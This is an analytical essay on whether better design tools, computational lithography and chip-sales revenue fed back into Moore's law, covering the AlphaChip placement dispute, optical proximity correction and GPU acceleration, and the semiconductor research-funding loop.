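Most of the later estimates come from consultancies. International Business Strategies put the cost of a design at $50 million to $90 million at the 32/28-nanometre node and $120 million to $200 million at the next node. Its later reports imply that the cost almost triples between 7 and 5 nanometres, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Chasing The Next Level Of Productivity*. Logic density roughly doubles at most from one node to the next, so on these figures the design cost per transistor would have risen.

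But the headline figures for new nodes describe the most complex chips on the market, which few companies design. Another consultancy, Semico, puts the average cost of designing the silicon in 2019 at $4.8 million across all nodes, according to SemiWiki's *Average silicon design cost for SoCs across all geometries*.

Figures for team sizes are harder to find, but the 2001 ITRS reported that verification engineers outnumbered designers two to one on microprocessor projects. The 2011 edition described verification teams as still growing fast. Even with simulation, checking a design took many engineers because there was far more to check.

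### Did design tools speed up Moore's law?

Design tools seem to have done little to raise the pace of transistor scaling directly. Manufacturing set the pace, and designers found ways to use the transistors it made possible. If design had been the limit, transistor counts would have grown no faster than the number of transistors engineers could design. In 2001, ITRS warned that design was falling behind manufacturing, yet noted that the industry invested far more in manufacturing technology than in design technology.

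According to ITRS, early automatic methods for laying out blocks, clock signals and power wiring substantially reduced chips' density, speed and power efficiency. Companies accepted this because engineers' time was scarcer than transistors. Computers also help to make masks and model manufacturing processes, which is a separate way that chips help make transistors smaller.

Design tools mattered indirectly. A new fab pays for itself only if customers have enough designs to fill it, and the ITRS warned that the cycle of investment was at risk without those designs. If engineers had still drawn chips by hand, smaller transistors would have been much less valuable, and firms would have had less reason to pay for the next generation. It is unclear how much this would have slowed Moore's law, because companies could have filled chips with more memory and more copies of the same cores.

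Design is also a large part of research spending. According to figures from International Business Strategies, developing the 32/28-nanometre process cost $1.2 billion, about as much as designing 13 to 24 chips for it. Better tools kept design costs lower than they would have been, but the cost of a leading-edge design still rose.

### Google's AlphaChip and its critics

In June 2021, researchers at Google published in *Nature* the best-known attempt to automate a difficult design step with machine learning. Their program, later named AlphaChip, arranges macros, which are large ready-made blocks such as memory arrays. It divides the chip into a grid and places the macros one at a time. Another routine then positions clusters of smaller gates around them. Each arrangement is scored on estimates of wire length and of how crowded the components and wires are. The program uses these scores to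 find better arrangements by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning.

The *Nature* paper reported that AlphaChip produced layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those of human experts on all the main measures. In 2022 another study at Google claimed that simulated annealing, a much older method, worked better. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout and keeps the improvements, but also accepts some changes for the worse, especially early on, to avoid getting stuck. A team at the University of California, San Diego then published its own critical assessment.

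Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that the San Diego team had not run the method properly. They said the team had skipped pre-training, in which AlphaChip learns from other chips. The team had also used a twentieth as many processes to collect training experience and half as many GPUs, stopped training too early, and tested on unrepresentative chips. They added that Alphabet, Google's parent company, uses AlphaChip in designing its most advanced chips.

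The San Diego team repeated the tests to answer these objections. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023, later revised) started from the pre-trained model that Google had released in August 2024. They doubled the suggested amount of training, collected experience with about ten times as many processes as before, and added designs for 7-nanometre technology. They still used eight GPUs instead of sixteen, but Google's guidance recommended eight.

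The comparison covered three designs, each in three manufacturing technologies. Annealing got the best score on AlphaChip's own measure in six of the nine cases. It produced shorter wiring than the pre-trained AlphaChip in seven cases, but AlphaChip did better on signal timing in six. On the two larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip on the final measures in five of six cases.

These are the results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor, in 45-nanometre technology:

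| Method | Wire length (Cadence = 100) | Total signal delay beyond target (ns) | AlphaChip's score (lower is better) | Computing used (CPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 143 | 1,487 | 0.97 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 125 | 3,013 | 0.88 | 896 |
| RePlAce, an academic program | 116 | 868 | 1.15 | 0.3 |
| Cadence's commercial program | 100 | 356 | 1.02 | 2.6 |
| Human expert | 112 | 322 | 1.26 | – |

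The human layout scored worst on the quick estimates that AlphaChip optimizes, but it had the best timing and the second-shortest wiring after the full design process. So at least on this chip, AlphaChip and annealing were both optimizing estimates that were a poor guide to the final result. AlphaChip relies on estimates because computing the real result for every attempt would take too long.

On public designs, the evidence favours the critics. Cadence's program had been available since 2019 and used about 8,000 times less computing than AlphaChip on BlackParrot. AlphaChip's results on Google's own chips are harder to judge because Google has released only one of its test designs, and neither its data nor its code was fully available by November 2025. Google's engineers may well get good results from AlphaChip, but we cannot tell from their use of it how much better it is than the alternatives.

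The potential time saving is also disputed. According to *A2Perf* (2025), a set of tests for AI agents, arranging a processor takes people months, but the experts in the San Diego study took less than 12 hours per design. Real products probably take much longer because engineers have to revise the layout as the rest of the chip changes. *A2Perf* also reports that designers use AlphaChip's open-source version to make a first arrangement, which they then refine by hand.

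### Language models and design agents

Newer systems use general-purpose AI models to guide existing design programs. *See it to Place it* (2026) uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to suggest, based on earlier layouts, where a specialised placement program should put macros. The researchers found that a single example was enough to lead the program to better solutions. They tested the system on circuits from 2004 and 2005 design contests and on Ariane, an open-source processor. Cheng and colleagues had criticised earlier machine-learning studies for relying on old contest circuits and for not reporting results after the full design process.

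Better tests are only now appearing. *PlaceReasoner-Beta* (2026) argues that methods for evaluating macro placement lag well behind the methods for doing it, and offers an open benchmark that measures power, speed, area and layout errors after routing. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) lists other benchmarks that test whether AI agents can write hardware descriptions, verify designs or repair bugs.

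Commercial AI tools for chip design are advancing faster than independent evaluation of them. In February 2026 Cadence announced an AI "super agent" for chip design and verification, and Siemens announced agents for its verification software. An announcement is weak evidence of a productivity gain, and a benchmark score is only slightly stronger evidence unless it predicts how many engineer-hours a company saves on a finished chip. Verification is a promising place to look for gains because it employs so many engineers.

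Semico estimated that EDA tools with AI could cut design costs by 25 to 30 percent. A saving of that size would raise productivity by only 33 to 43 percent, about as much as designers gained every 13 to 16 months, on average, between 1990 and 2011. The estimate predates the current agents, which may save more.

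## Did better computers speed up chip manufacturing?

Better computers let chipmakers print patterns that their lithography machines would otherwise have blurred beyond use. But the computation needed to design masks grew faster than processors improved, so chipmakers also had to buy more processors and find better methods. Computers therefore seem to have done more to make later nodes possible than to make them arrive sooner.

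### Why masks need correction

Light spreads out as it passes through a small opening. The finer the pattern on a mask, the wider the angles at which light leaves it, and a lens can't collect the light at the widest angles. The image on the wafer therefore lacks the finest detail. Corners come out round, lines come out too short, and the width of a line depends on how close its neighbours are.

How much this matters depends on k1, the factor in the lithography formula that covers everything except wavelength and aperture. Engineers generally have to correct for the distortion once k1 falls below about 0.6. An immersion machine reaches that point at features of 86 nanometres, above its physical limit of 36 nanometres.

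The usual remedy is optical proximity correction (OPC), which deliberately distorts the mask so that the pattern prints correctly. In rule-based correction, engineers list the changes in a table. An isolated line might get slightly wider, and a line end might get a "hammerhead", a small block that stops it from printing short. Engineers can also put bars beside an isolated line. These are too thin to print, but they make the light behave as if the line had neighbours.

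A table works as long as the result depends on one or two neighbours. When features became much smaller than the wavelength, each one affected many others, and no table could list all the combinations. Model-based correction instead simulates how each pattern will print. Commercial programs that could do this for a whole chip appeared around 1997.

### One pattern through the correction loop

Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI*, a study by NVIDIA and imec, describe the loop in detail. The program divides the outline of every shape into short segments, then repeats these steps:

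1. Simulate the light that reaches the wafer, and calculate where the edges will print.
2. Measure how far each printed edge is from where it should be.
3. Propose a move for each segment, based on how far the printed edge shifts when the mask edge shifts.
4. Check the new shapes against the rules for what a mask maker can produce, such as minimum gaps, and accept only the moves that pass.
5. Start again with the new mask.

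Most of the physics is in the simulation. The program calculates the brightness at each point on the wafer as a sum:

brightness = w₁ × |mask ∗ b₁|² + w₂ × |mask ∗ b₂|² + …

Each term applies a blur, b, to the mask pattern, then squares the result and multiplies it by a weight, w. The blur depends on the lens and the light source. A further blur accounts for the chemistry of the light-sensitive film, and an edge prints where the blurred brightness crosses a threshold. Because of the squaring, the combined effect of two neighbouring shapes isn't the sum of their separate effects. A program therefore can't correct the shapes one by one and has to repeat the loop.

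Suppose the ends of two lines should face each other, 28 nanometres apart. The numbers here are invented, and mask distances are scaled to their size on the wafer.

| Round | Gap on the mask (nm) | Simulated gap on the wafer (nm) | Error at each line end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 28 | 46 | 9 nm too short |
| 1 | 16 | 25 | 1.5 nm too long |
| 2 | 18 | 28 | None |

If each nanometre of movement on the mask shifts the printed edge by 1.5 nanometres, the program extends both ends by 6 nanometres. But the ends are now closer together and affect each other more, so the printed ends overshoot. The program then moves each end back by 1 nanometre. If mask gaps had to be at least 20 nanometres wide, the program would have to leave some of the error uncorrected.

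The program went through 16 rounds in the conventional version of the loop that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used. Their 25 test layouts held 1.6 billion shapes in 22 square millimetres. At that density, one layer of the largest chip a standard machine can expose, about 858 square millimetres, would hold roughly 60 billion shapes.

### Changing the light source, and working backwards

Engineers can also adjust the angles from which light reaches the mask, since different patterns print best under different illumination. Source-mask optimisation searches for the best combination of light source and mask, typically by alternating between them, improving one while the other stays fixed.

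*Efficient Bilevel Source Mask Optimization* (2024) explains why this takes so much computing. The short sum above is fast because it combines the source and lens in advance, but the program then can't vary the source separately. To vary it, the program has to use an older, slower method that adds up the images from many individual points in the light source.

Inverse lithography starts from the pattern that should appear on the wafer and computes a mask that would produce it, whereas ordinary correction adjusts the edges of the original design. The resulting masks often have curved shapes that look little like the circuit. They print better, but Mukhopadhyay and colleagues say they typically take ten times as much computing as ordinary correction. Researchers had described the technique for two decades, but computing time largely ruled it out for whole chips, according to Singh in *TSMC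 and NVIDIA Transform Semiconductor Manufacturing With Accelerated Computing*.

### How much computing a set of masks takes

Most of the published figures come from companies that sell hardware or software for computational lithography. In the table below, the figures for 2006 come from *Future challenges in computational lithography*, by an engineer at Brion Technologies, in Semiconductor Digest. Those for the 65- and 22-nanometre nodes come from Word and Zhang (2010), of the software company Mentor Graphics, and the last figure comes from NVIDIA (2024).

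| What the computers correct | Computing needed |
|---|---|
| A microprocessor in 2006, assuming ideal focus and exposure | 10 processor-years |
| The same chip, allowing for variations in both | 100 processor-years |
| A 65 nm design, in an acceptable time | 200 processors (an example) |
| A 22 nm design in the same time, with no better methods or hardware | 200,000 processors |
| A typical set of masks in 2024 | 30 million processor-hours or more, or about 3,400 processor-years |

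Thirty million processor-hours of work would take 100,000 processors twelve and a half days. NVIDIA estimates that this work takes tens of billions of processor-hours a year in total.

Computing time rose from 10 processor-years in 2006 to 3,400 in 2024, a 340-fold increase, or a doubling about every two years. This comparison is rough. If the 2024 masks allowed for variations in focus and exposure, 100 processor-years is a fairer starting point, and the increase is 34-fold. "Processor" may also have meant a whole chip in 2006 and a single core in 2024.

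The amount of computation rose for several reasons besides the number of shapes. *Efficient hardware usage in the mask tapeout flow* (2009) reports that more layers needed correction at each node. Multiple patterning also split some layers across several masks, and smaller tolerances required finer simulation grids. Programs had once treated a mask as perfectly flat, but when its openings became nearly as narrow as they were deep, the programs had to account for light scattering off the sides of the openings.

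The short wavelength of extreme ultraviolet light raises k1, which reduces the need for correction, but mask and lens materials handle this light poorly, so chipmakers still need some (Levinson, Higgins and colleagues, *EUV OPC for the 20-nm node and beyond*, 2012). A given amount of energy also delivers fewer photons, which adds random variation that programs have to model.

### The move to graphics processors

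Lithographers have long used hardware developed for other purposes. Levenson, then editor of *Microlithography World*, reported that IBM had run lithography simulations on its BlueGene supercomputer. Mentor Graphics adopted the Cell, a chip developed for Sony's PlayStation 3. Graphics processors (GPUs), also developed for games, suit the work because they can calculate many parts of an image at once.

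But simulating the image often takes only about half of the running time. Even if GPUs made it instantaneous, the program would run only about twice as fast, a limit known as Amdahl's law. Much of the remaining time goes to geometry, such as finding which edges are close together, which is harder to divide among thousands of small processors. NVIDIA's cuLitho software, introduced in 2023 with its partners TSMC, Synopsys and ASML, moves nearly all of these steps to GPUs.

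On the 25 layouts, cuLitho ran 34 times faster on average than the version for ordinary processors. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict the corrected mask, so the loop started closer to the answer and needed half as many rounds. That raised the average speedup to 57 times, not counting the time to train the network.

They also modelled a data centre that corrects 30 full-size layers a day. In the model, 353 GPU systems replace 40,690 servers that use older AMD processors, and power use falls from 37.6 to 2.9 megawatts. But the computing cost per layer falls only 5.7-fold, because each GPU system costs much more than a server.

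In 2024 NVIDIA reported that cuLitho had run 45 times faster for curved masks and nearly 60 times faster for conventional ones in joint tests with TSMC. The gain reported in NVIDIA (2026) is much smaller, a 20 to 50 percent improvement in TSMC's "cost effectiveness or cycle time" for the same cost of ownership. Even a 50 percent cut in running time would only double the speed. The later figure may be lower because TSMC is comparing GPUs with newer processors, or with as many ordinary processors as the same money would buy. TSMC may also be using some of the gain to make more exact masks. The 20 to 50 percent figure is probably the better guide to what faster chips have done for production so far.

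It is reasonably well established that TSMC uses cuLitho. In March 2024 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the company was moving the software into production, and in October Singh said the move was still under way. In June 2026 NVIDIA announced that TSMC "is using" it, and Wei mentioned lithography among the areas where TSMC uses NVIDIA's technology. The 2024 and 2026 announcements do not specify which nodes or what share of masks cuLitho covers, and they do not mention ASML. Synopsys has adapted its correction program, Proteus, for cuLitho, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used that version in their tests.

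### Simulating the process instead of running it

Chipmakers also simulate manufacturing steps and the resulting transistors, a practice known as "technology computer-aided design" (TCAD). Two programs from Stanford University shaped the field. SUPREM, from the late 1970s, simulated the manufacturing process, and PISCES, from the mid-1980s, simulated the finished device.

To make a transistor, engineers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to the silicon and then heat it. Heating repairs damage to the crystal but also makes the dopants spread. In the simplest case, the distance they spread is proportional to

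√(D × t)

where t is the heating time and D measures how easily the atoms move at that temperature. Halving the time therefore reduces the spread by about 30 percent, the same proportion by which a new node traditionally shrank everything else.

SUPREM and its successors divide the silicon into a grid and calculate, in small time steps, how dopants move between cells. A device simulator uses the result to solve equations for voltage and charge flow, which gives the current at each gate voltage. An engineer choosing among five doses of dopant and five temperatures can simulate all 25 combinations, then make only the best two or three on test wafers.

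Smaller transistors needed more detailed models. At a concentration of 10¹⁸ dopant atoms per cubic centimetre, a cube of silicon 20 nanometres across contains only about eight dopant atoms, so the average concentration is a poor guide to any one transistor. ITRS's *Modeling and Simulation* (2011) lists modeling individual dopant atoms among the field's difficult problems. Other simulations calculate the properties of new materials from quantum mechanics. NVIDIA reports that its software makes such chemistry simulations at TSMC run 50 times faster on average.

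Simulation still depends on experiments. ITRS's *Modeling and Simulation* (2003) reported that poor knowledge of the materials and chemical reactions limited predictions of how equipment affects etching and deposition. Eight years later, checking models against experiments was still difficult in every area. Most manufacturing steps involve several physical effects at once, and a model fitted only to old measurements can fail on a new process. Semiconductor Engineering's *Automate And Speed Up TCAD Calibration With Expert Modules* describes adjusting simulators to match test wafers as essential for accurate predictions. Machine learning can speed up this adjustment, but test wafers are still required.

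The savings are hard to measure because a company develops each process only once, so it has no matching project without simulation to compare. The 2003 and 2011 roadmaps both call TCAD "one of the few enabling methodologies that can reduce development cycle times and costs", but give no percentage. SemiWiki puts research for the 3- and 2-nanometre nodes at nearly $10 billion each. If simulation saved even a tenth of that, it would be worth about $1 billion per node. But the 2011 roadmap postponed several goals because modelling research had too little funding, so the industry did not always act as if the returns were that large.

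### How strong was the feedback?

Mask correction is the clearest case of tool feedback in this history, because chips directly helped make smaller transistors. In Intel's (2009) tests of its own processors, correction ran up to 13.2 times faster on newer processors than on the oldest ones tested.

The need for computing rose much faster. Word and Zhang estimated that correcting a 22-nanometre design would take 1,000 times as much computing as a 65-nanometre one if nothing improved. The two nodes are three generations apart, so the work would grow about tenfold each time density doubled. Their company kept the total increase in running time below tenfold by using newer processors, Cell chips and better software, which together made the work at least 100 times faster.

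Much of that came from better methods. Older programs calculated the brightness only at selected points, and denser layouts needed more of them. Newer programs calculated it everywhere at once, with a computing time that depended mainly on the area of the chip. Faster processors also offered smaller gains once clock rates stopped rising around 2004.

Each generation of chips had masks that took longer to calculate than the last, even though the computers doing the calculations were faster. Companies made up for this by using more computers and doing more research on software. Faster chips helped produce the next generation but did not speed up progress by themselves, so this part of Moore's law was both self-reinforcing and bought with rising investment.

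The lithography formula gives a rough idea of how much correction contributed. Reducing k1 from 0.6 to its limit of 0.25 makes features 2.4 times narrower and density almost six times higher, which is about 2.5 doublings. Density doubled nearly 19 times between 1969 and 2014, so 2.5 doublings is about six years of progress at the average rate. Better light-sensitive films and lighting also helped lower k1, so computers account for only part of the gain, and chipmakers can't repeat it once k1 reaches its limit.

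This calculation probably understates what the industry would have lost without correction. In multiple patterning, edges from separate masks have to line up, and uncorrected errors could ruin the chip. Extreme ultraviolet machines need correction even when k1 is fairly high. Correction was also most valuable when the industry had few other ways to shrink features. Word and Zhang wrote in 2010 that much of the industry's ability to shrink features now came from computation, because 193-nanometre light had reached its limits. ITRS's *Modeling and Simulation* (2005) credits simulation with "substantial support" for extending optical lithography to smaller nodes.

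Without this computing, then, the later nodes would have arrived years late or not at all. But Intel took about two years per node between 1994 and 2014, even though the computing available for masks increased enormously. This steady pace is consistent with better computers overcoming new obstacles as they appeared, rather than removing the main limit on the pace.

Faster correction can also improve chips without saving time. When Mukhopadhyay and colleagues made cuLitho also correct for slightly wrong focus, its speed advantage fell from 34 times to 14 times, but the range of focus that gave acceptable prints on real wafers widened from 59 to 80 nanometres. The masks in the comparison had no focus correction, so the improvement came from adding it. Ordinary processors could also have done this, but the researchers considered the computation prohibitive.

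### What faster computers cannot shorten

A wafer for an advanced processor typically spends around three months in the fab, passing through thousands of steps. Engineers can't know whether a complete chip works until the wafer comes out. They then measure it, change the process and start another wafer. Repeating this cycle takes up much of the time needed to develop a node.

Suppose a cycle takes two weeks to correct the masks, twelve to process the wafers and two to analyse the results. Making the correction instantaneous would shorten the cycle from 16 weeks to 14, so engineers could fit in 14 percent more cycles. If the analysis were instantaneous too, they could fit in 33 percent more. Amdahl's law applies again here, because the fab would still take twelve weeks to process the wafers however fast the computers became.

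Companies can avoid some of the delay by putting a wafer through only the few steps they want to study, which takes much less time. Or they can start many wafers with different settings to learn more from each run, using simulation to help choose the settings. Computers can also reduce the time that wafers spend waiting for a machine. TSMC uses GPUs to plan wafers' routes through the fab, but NVIDIA reports only "notable improvements" in productivity, without giving a number.

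Finding rare defects is also slow because engineers have to examine a lot of silicon, however fast their computers are. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues took about 1.5 million measurements from their test wafers. If none of 1.5 million features had failed, engineers could be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about one in 500,000 would fail. At that rate, a chip with a billion such features could still have about 2,000 faults.

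TSMC also uses AI to classify defects in inspection images, which helps engineers find more of them on each wafer. But some faults come from a contaminated chemical or a worn machine part, and a simulation can't predict these unless somebody knows to include them.

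## Did chip sales pay for chip research?

Chip sales grew fast enough between 1971 and 2014 to pay for the growth in chip research. Sales grew partly because chips took a larger share of world spending and partly because the world economy expanded. Cheaper and better chips probably explain no more than about two-thirds of the growth in sales, after adjusting for rising incomes.

### The funding loop

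In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, Thompson and Spanuth describe the funding feedback as a loop that many new products go through. For many of them it winds down fairly soon, because research gets too difficult or the market stops growing. The economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg coined the term "general purpose technology" for products with so many uses that the loop can run for decades. For chips, it has five links:

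1. Research makes transistors cheaper.
2. People find more uses for them.
3. Total chip sales rise.
4. Firms spend part of the extra revenue on research.
5. That research makes transistors cheaper again.

The third link is the least certain, because a firm that sells more transistors at a lower price can still end up with less money.

### When a lower price brings in more money

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity sold rises when the price falls by 1 percent. Revenue rises after a price cut only if the elasticity is above 1. Suppose a company sells 100 million memory chips at $10 each and spends 15 percent of its revenue on research. A new process then lets it cut the price to $7.

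| Elasticity | Chips sold at $7 | Revenue (was $1,000 million) | Research budget (was $150 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 120 million | $837 million | $126 million |
| 1 | 143 million | $1,000 million | $150 million |
| 1.5 | 171 million | $1,195 million | $179 million |

When memory prices fall, demand often grows too little within a single year to keep revenue from falling. In 2019, prices dropped and memory revenue fell by 33 percent, according to figures from the market research firm IC Insights published in Design & Reuse. Over longer periods, demand responds more to price because buyers can design products that use more memory.

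Processors are harder to judge because most buyers need only one per computer. A better processor at the same price raises sales mainly by creating new uses or by leading people to replace their machines sooner. Thompson and Spanuth report that the second effect weakened as progress slowed. Intel's chief executive said in 2016 that people were replacing PCs every five to six years instead of every four. Americans kept their smartphones for 23 months on average in 2014 and 31 months in 2018. With the same number of users, those changes would cut yearly sales of PCs by 20 to 33 percent and of phones by about 26 percent. Slower chip progress is one possible cause, and rising phone prices are another.

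### Chip sales since 1957

World chip sales grew 100-fold between 1957 and 1979, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. The table below adds a 1971 figure from the market research firm Dataquest (1975) and the firm's preliminary figure for 2000, as reported by the journalist Scott Bekker (2001). The 2010 and 2020 figures come from the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Global Semiconductor Sales Hit Record $298.3 Billion in 2010* (2011) and *Global Semiconductor Sales Increase 6.5% to $439 billion in 2020*. The last two figures come from World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), an industry body, as reported in Libnanews' *Semi-conducteurs : WSTS prévoit 2 600 milliards de dollars de ventes en 2027* (2026).

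| Year | World chip sales ($ billion) | Yearly growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 0.1 | – |
| 1964 | 1 | 39% |
| 1971 | 2.5 | 14% |
| 1979 | 10 | 19% |
| 2000 | 222 | 16% |
| 2010 | 298 | 3% |
| 2020 | 439 | 4% |
| 2025 | 796 | 13% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 1,803 | 127% |

Firms earned more mainly by selling more devices. They shipped 32.6 billion in 1978 and 1,046 billion in 2018, including simple parts such as single diodes, according to Semiconductor Digest (2020). Although transistors became cheaper, the average price of a device rose from about 30 cents in the late 1970s to a little over 40 cents in 2020, before adjusting for inflation. Buyers got far more transistors for their money.

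Between 2000 and 2020, sales grew only 3 to 4 percent a year, although transistor counts kept rising for most of those years. Cheaper transistors evidently brought in much less new money than they had before, which fits poorly with the simplest version of the loop.

### Research as a share of sales

Research spending has broadly followed sales. It grew by 4.0 percent a year in the decade to 2015, according to Design & Reuse's *Semiconductor R&D Growth Slows in 2015* (2016), which is close to the growth of sales in that period. However, the share of sales that chip firms spend on research has not been steady. These are IC Insights' estimates, from Design & Reuse, EDACafe (2020) and EDACafe (2022):

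| Period | Research as a share of chip sales |
|---|---|
| Late 1970s and early 1980s | 7–8% |
| Early 1990s | 10–12% |
| 2008 | 17.5% |
| 2012 | 16.7% |
| 2018 | 13.0% |
| 2019 | 14.6%, later put at 15.1% |
| 2021 | 13.1% |

Firms spent $56.5 billion on chip research in 2016, according to I-Connect007's *Intel Continues to Drive Semiconductor Industry R&D Spending*. That was about 16.5 percent of sales, more than twice the share around 1980. Sales rose about 34-fold over the same period, so research spending doubled about 6.2 times in current dollars. Sales growth accounted for 5.1 of those doublings and the rising share for 1.1.

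The rising share supports the "bought" account, because firms had to spend more of each dollar they earned on research to keep the technology advancing. They could not have done this indefinitely. At the rate of increase between 1980 and 2016, research would have taken more than a third of sales by the early 2050s.

Firms also kept research going when sales fell. EDACafe reports that chip research spending has declined in only four years since the 1980s. In 2019 it fell by 1 percent while sales fell by 12 percent. Because research spending changes less than sales, its share of sales drops in good years. IC Insights attributes the low shares in 2017 and 2018 mainly to a surge in memory revenue. Firms seem to set research budgets by the sales they expect over several years, so a short boom adds less to research than its size suggests.

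### How much of the growth did chips cause?

Chip sales can pay for more researchers only if they grow faster than wages. The simplest way to adjust for wages is to divide sales by US GDP per person, which Bloom and colleagues also used as an alternative to skilled wages when they measured research effort. Between 1971 and 2014, in current dollars, US GDP per person rose almost tenfold, world output rose about 24-fold, and world chip sales rose about 130-fold, to roughly $330 billion.

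| Quantity | Rise, 1971–2014 | Rise per doubling of the transistor count |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales as a share of world output | 5.4-fold | 8% |
| World output ÷ US GDP per person | 2.4-fold | 4% |
| Chip sales ÷ US GDP per person | 13-fold | 13% |
| Research spending ÷ US GDP per person | 11-fold | 12% |

The third row is the product of the first two. Sales grew slightly faster than research effort, so the industry could have paid for the extra research without more generous outside funding. But each doubling of the transistor count needed about 12 percent more research effort, and chips' growing share of world output brought in only about 8 percent more money. The growing world economy supplied most of the difference.

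The 8 percent figure is too high if other inventions created some of the demand. The internet, for instance, led people to buy computers for reasons that had little to do with the price of a transistor. The figure is too low in another way, because chips also helped the economy grow. Thompson and Spanuth cite an estimate that information technology produced a third of US productivity growth since 1974. If chips also caused a third of the economy's contribution, their contribution would rise to between 9 and 10 percent, which is still less than 12 percent.

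These figures also give a rough elasticity for the whole market. Chips' share of world output rose about 4 percent a year, and Flamm calculates that Moore's law should have cut the cost of a transistor by 21 to 30 percent a year. If cheaper transistors caused the whole rise in share, and demand otherwise grew in line with the economy, the elasticity was about 1.1 to 1.2. Many of the chips sold used older technology whose cost fell more slowly, which would make the implied elasticity higher. Even an elasticity slightly above 1 was enough to enlarge the market several times over, because prices fell so far.

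A weak world economy could also reduce chip sales. Dataquest's 1976 figures show world sales falling from $5.1 billion in 1974 to $4.1 billion in 1975, in the recession that followed the oil crisis. Chips were still improving quickly in those years, so the fall in demand came from outside the loop.

### Money from outside the chip market

The first computers were expensive and had only a few valuable uses, many of them in the military and the space programme. Military and space buyers helped start the loop by paying high prices for early chips when few others would. Without them, the commercial market would probably have developed later.

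Military demand explains much less of the growth after 1971. Even if governments had bought every chip sold that year, their purchases would have equalled only a thirteenth of the 2014 market, after adjusting for GDP per person. Civilian demand was also growing quickly. Japan bought 27 percent of the world's chips in 1971, according to Dataquest. By 1974 each Japanese manufacturer was making one to two million low-power chips a month, and the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan credits these chips with promoting new consumer electronics.

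Telephone and computer companies were a more important outside source of funding. AT&T and IBM did a great deal of chip research but made many chips for their own use, so they could pay for the research out of phone bills and computer sales. In Bloom and colleagues' revised data, most of the research for 1971 seems to have taken place in companies with other large sources of income, although some of these, such as Toshiba and Hitachi, also sold chips.

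Specialised chip firms took over research that conglomerates had once paid for. This probably explains why total research effort grew slightly more slowly than chip sales, even though chip firms more than doubled the share of sales they spent on research. Chip sales therefore paid for less of the research in 1971 than the totals suggest, and for a growing share as they replaced phone bills as a source of funding.

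Governments have also supported chip research. EDACafe lists imec in Belgium, Leti in France, the Industrial Technology Research Institute in Taiwan and SEMATECH in the United States among government-funded laboratories and industry cooperatives. TSMC grew out of the Taiwanese institute. Japan, South Korea and China have helped their chipmakers with joint research programmes, cheap credit or state investment.

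Government subsidies were probably small compared with company research in most years. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 appropriated $52.7 billion for the US industry, according to Moris and Rhodes in *U.S. Business R&D in Semiconductor-Related Industries*. Much of that was for factories, and it covers several years. Chip companies spent about $64 billion on research in 2020 alone, or 14.5 percent of that year's sales. But a small subsidy can still matter if it pays for work that no single firm would do, or helps a new firm survive until it can pay for its own research. TechInsights' *The R&D Crisis redux* lists subsidies, consolidation and collaboration as ways to cover research costs that firms now struggle to meet.

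New entrants brought in outside money before they had large chip sales. Samsung, which could draw on its other businesses, spent 25 percent of its chip sales on research in 2001 and 8 percent in 2010, according to Design & Reuse. We would expect this drop if a newcomer first pays for research with outside money and then earns it back. However, chip sales collapsed across the industry in 2001, which would have raised the percentage for any firm that kept its researchers.

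### How the loop could run backwards

Thompson and Spanuth argue that the same links can slow progress. If processors improve more slowly, fewer people buy new ones. Firms then have less money for research that is getting more expensive, and progress slows further. They expect this to split computing between universal processors, which can run any program, and specialised processors that do a few kinds of calculation very well.

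A specialised processor costs a lot to design, so it pays only if buyers can use it for long enough before universal processors catch up. If it starts out twice as fast, universal processors catch up in less than two years when they improve by 48 percent a year, but take nine years when they improve by only 8 percent a year.

Thompson and Spanuth use a fuller version of this comparison to calculate how many specialised processors a company must make to justify the cost:

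| Speed advantage | Universal processors improve 48% a year | Universal processors improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

As more users switch to specialised processors, universal ones lose sales and improve more slowly, which makes switching attractive to still more users. People who run programs that don't suit specialised hardware, such as many databases, are left with processors that hardly improve. There is good evidence that users were switching, since in 2018 the machines that joined the list of the 500 fastest supercomputers got more of their performance from specialised processors than from universal ones for the first time.

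The estimate of 8 percent a year for 2008–2013 is less reliable. Thompson and Spanuth's data on processor prices come from the official US price index, which probably missed much of the improvement in those years. The more plausible figure, based on Byrne and colleagues' data, is that the price per unit of performance fell 31 percent a year, which means performance per dollar rose about 45 percent a year. That rate applies to programs that can use many cores at once, which are often the ones that suit specialised chips. Improvement did slow sharply for programs that can use only one core, but these have little to gain from most specialised hardware.

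It is also unclear whether specialisation takes money away from manufacturing research. Thompson and Spanuth assume that specialised processors can use the latest manufacturing process, and TSMC makes both Nvidia's AI processors and Apple's phone chips. Each company pays for its own designs, but they share the cost of developing the process through the price of their wafers. Specialisation reduces the money for new processes if companies choose older ones to save on design. In 2018, making a specialised chip cost about $80 million with the latest process and $30 million with an older one. Cutting-edge chips brought in perhaps 30 percent of the industry's revenue in 2016, so research on new processes already depended on a minority of sales.

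### Who earned the money from the AI boom?

The market has since grown much faster than Thompson and Spanuth expected, largely because of demand for specialised AI hardware. In 2025, AI chips made up nearly a third of all chip sales, and Nvidia's chip revenue was $53 billion higher than Samsung's, according to Gartner (2026).

In 2026 most of the extra money went to memory makers. The next table compares the 2024 sales in WSTS (2025) with the WSTS forecast of December 2026:

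| Product | 2024 ($ billion) | 2026 forecast ($ billion) | Share of the added revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 166 | 1,023 | 73% |
| Logic, including AI processors | 216 | 464 | 21% |
| All other chips | 249 | 315 | 6% |
| Total | 631 | 1,803 | 100% |

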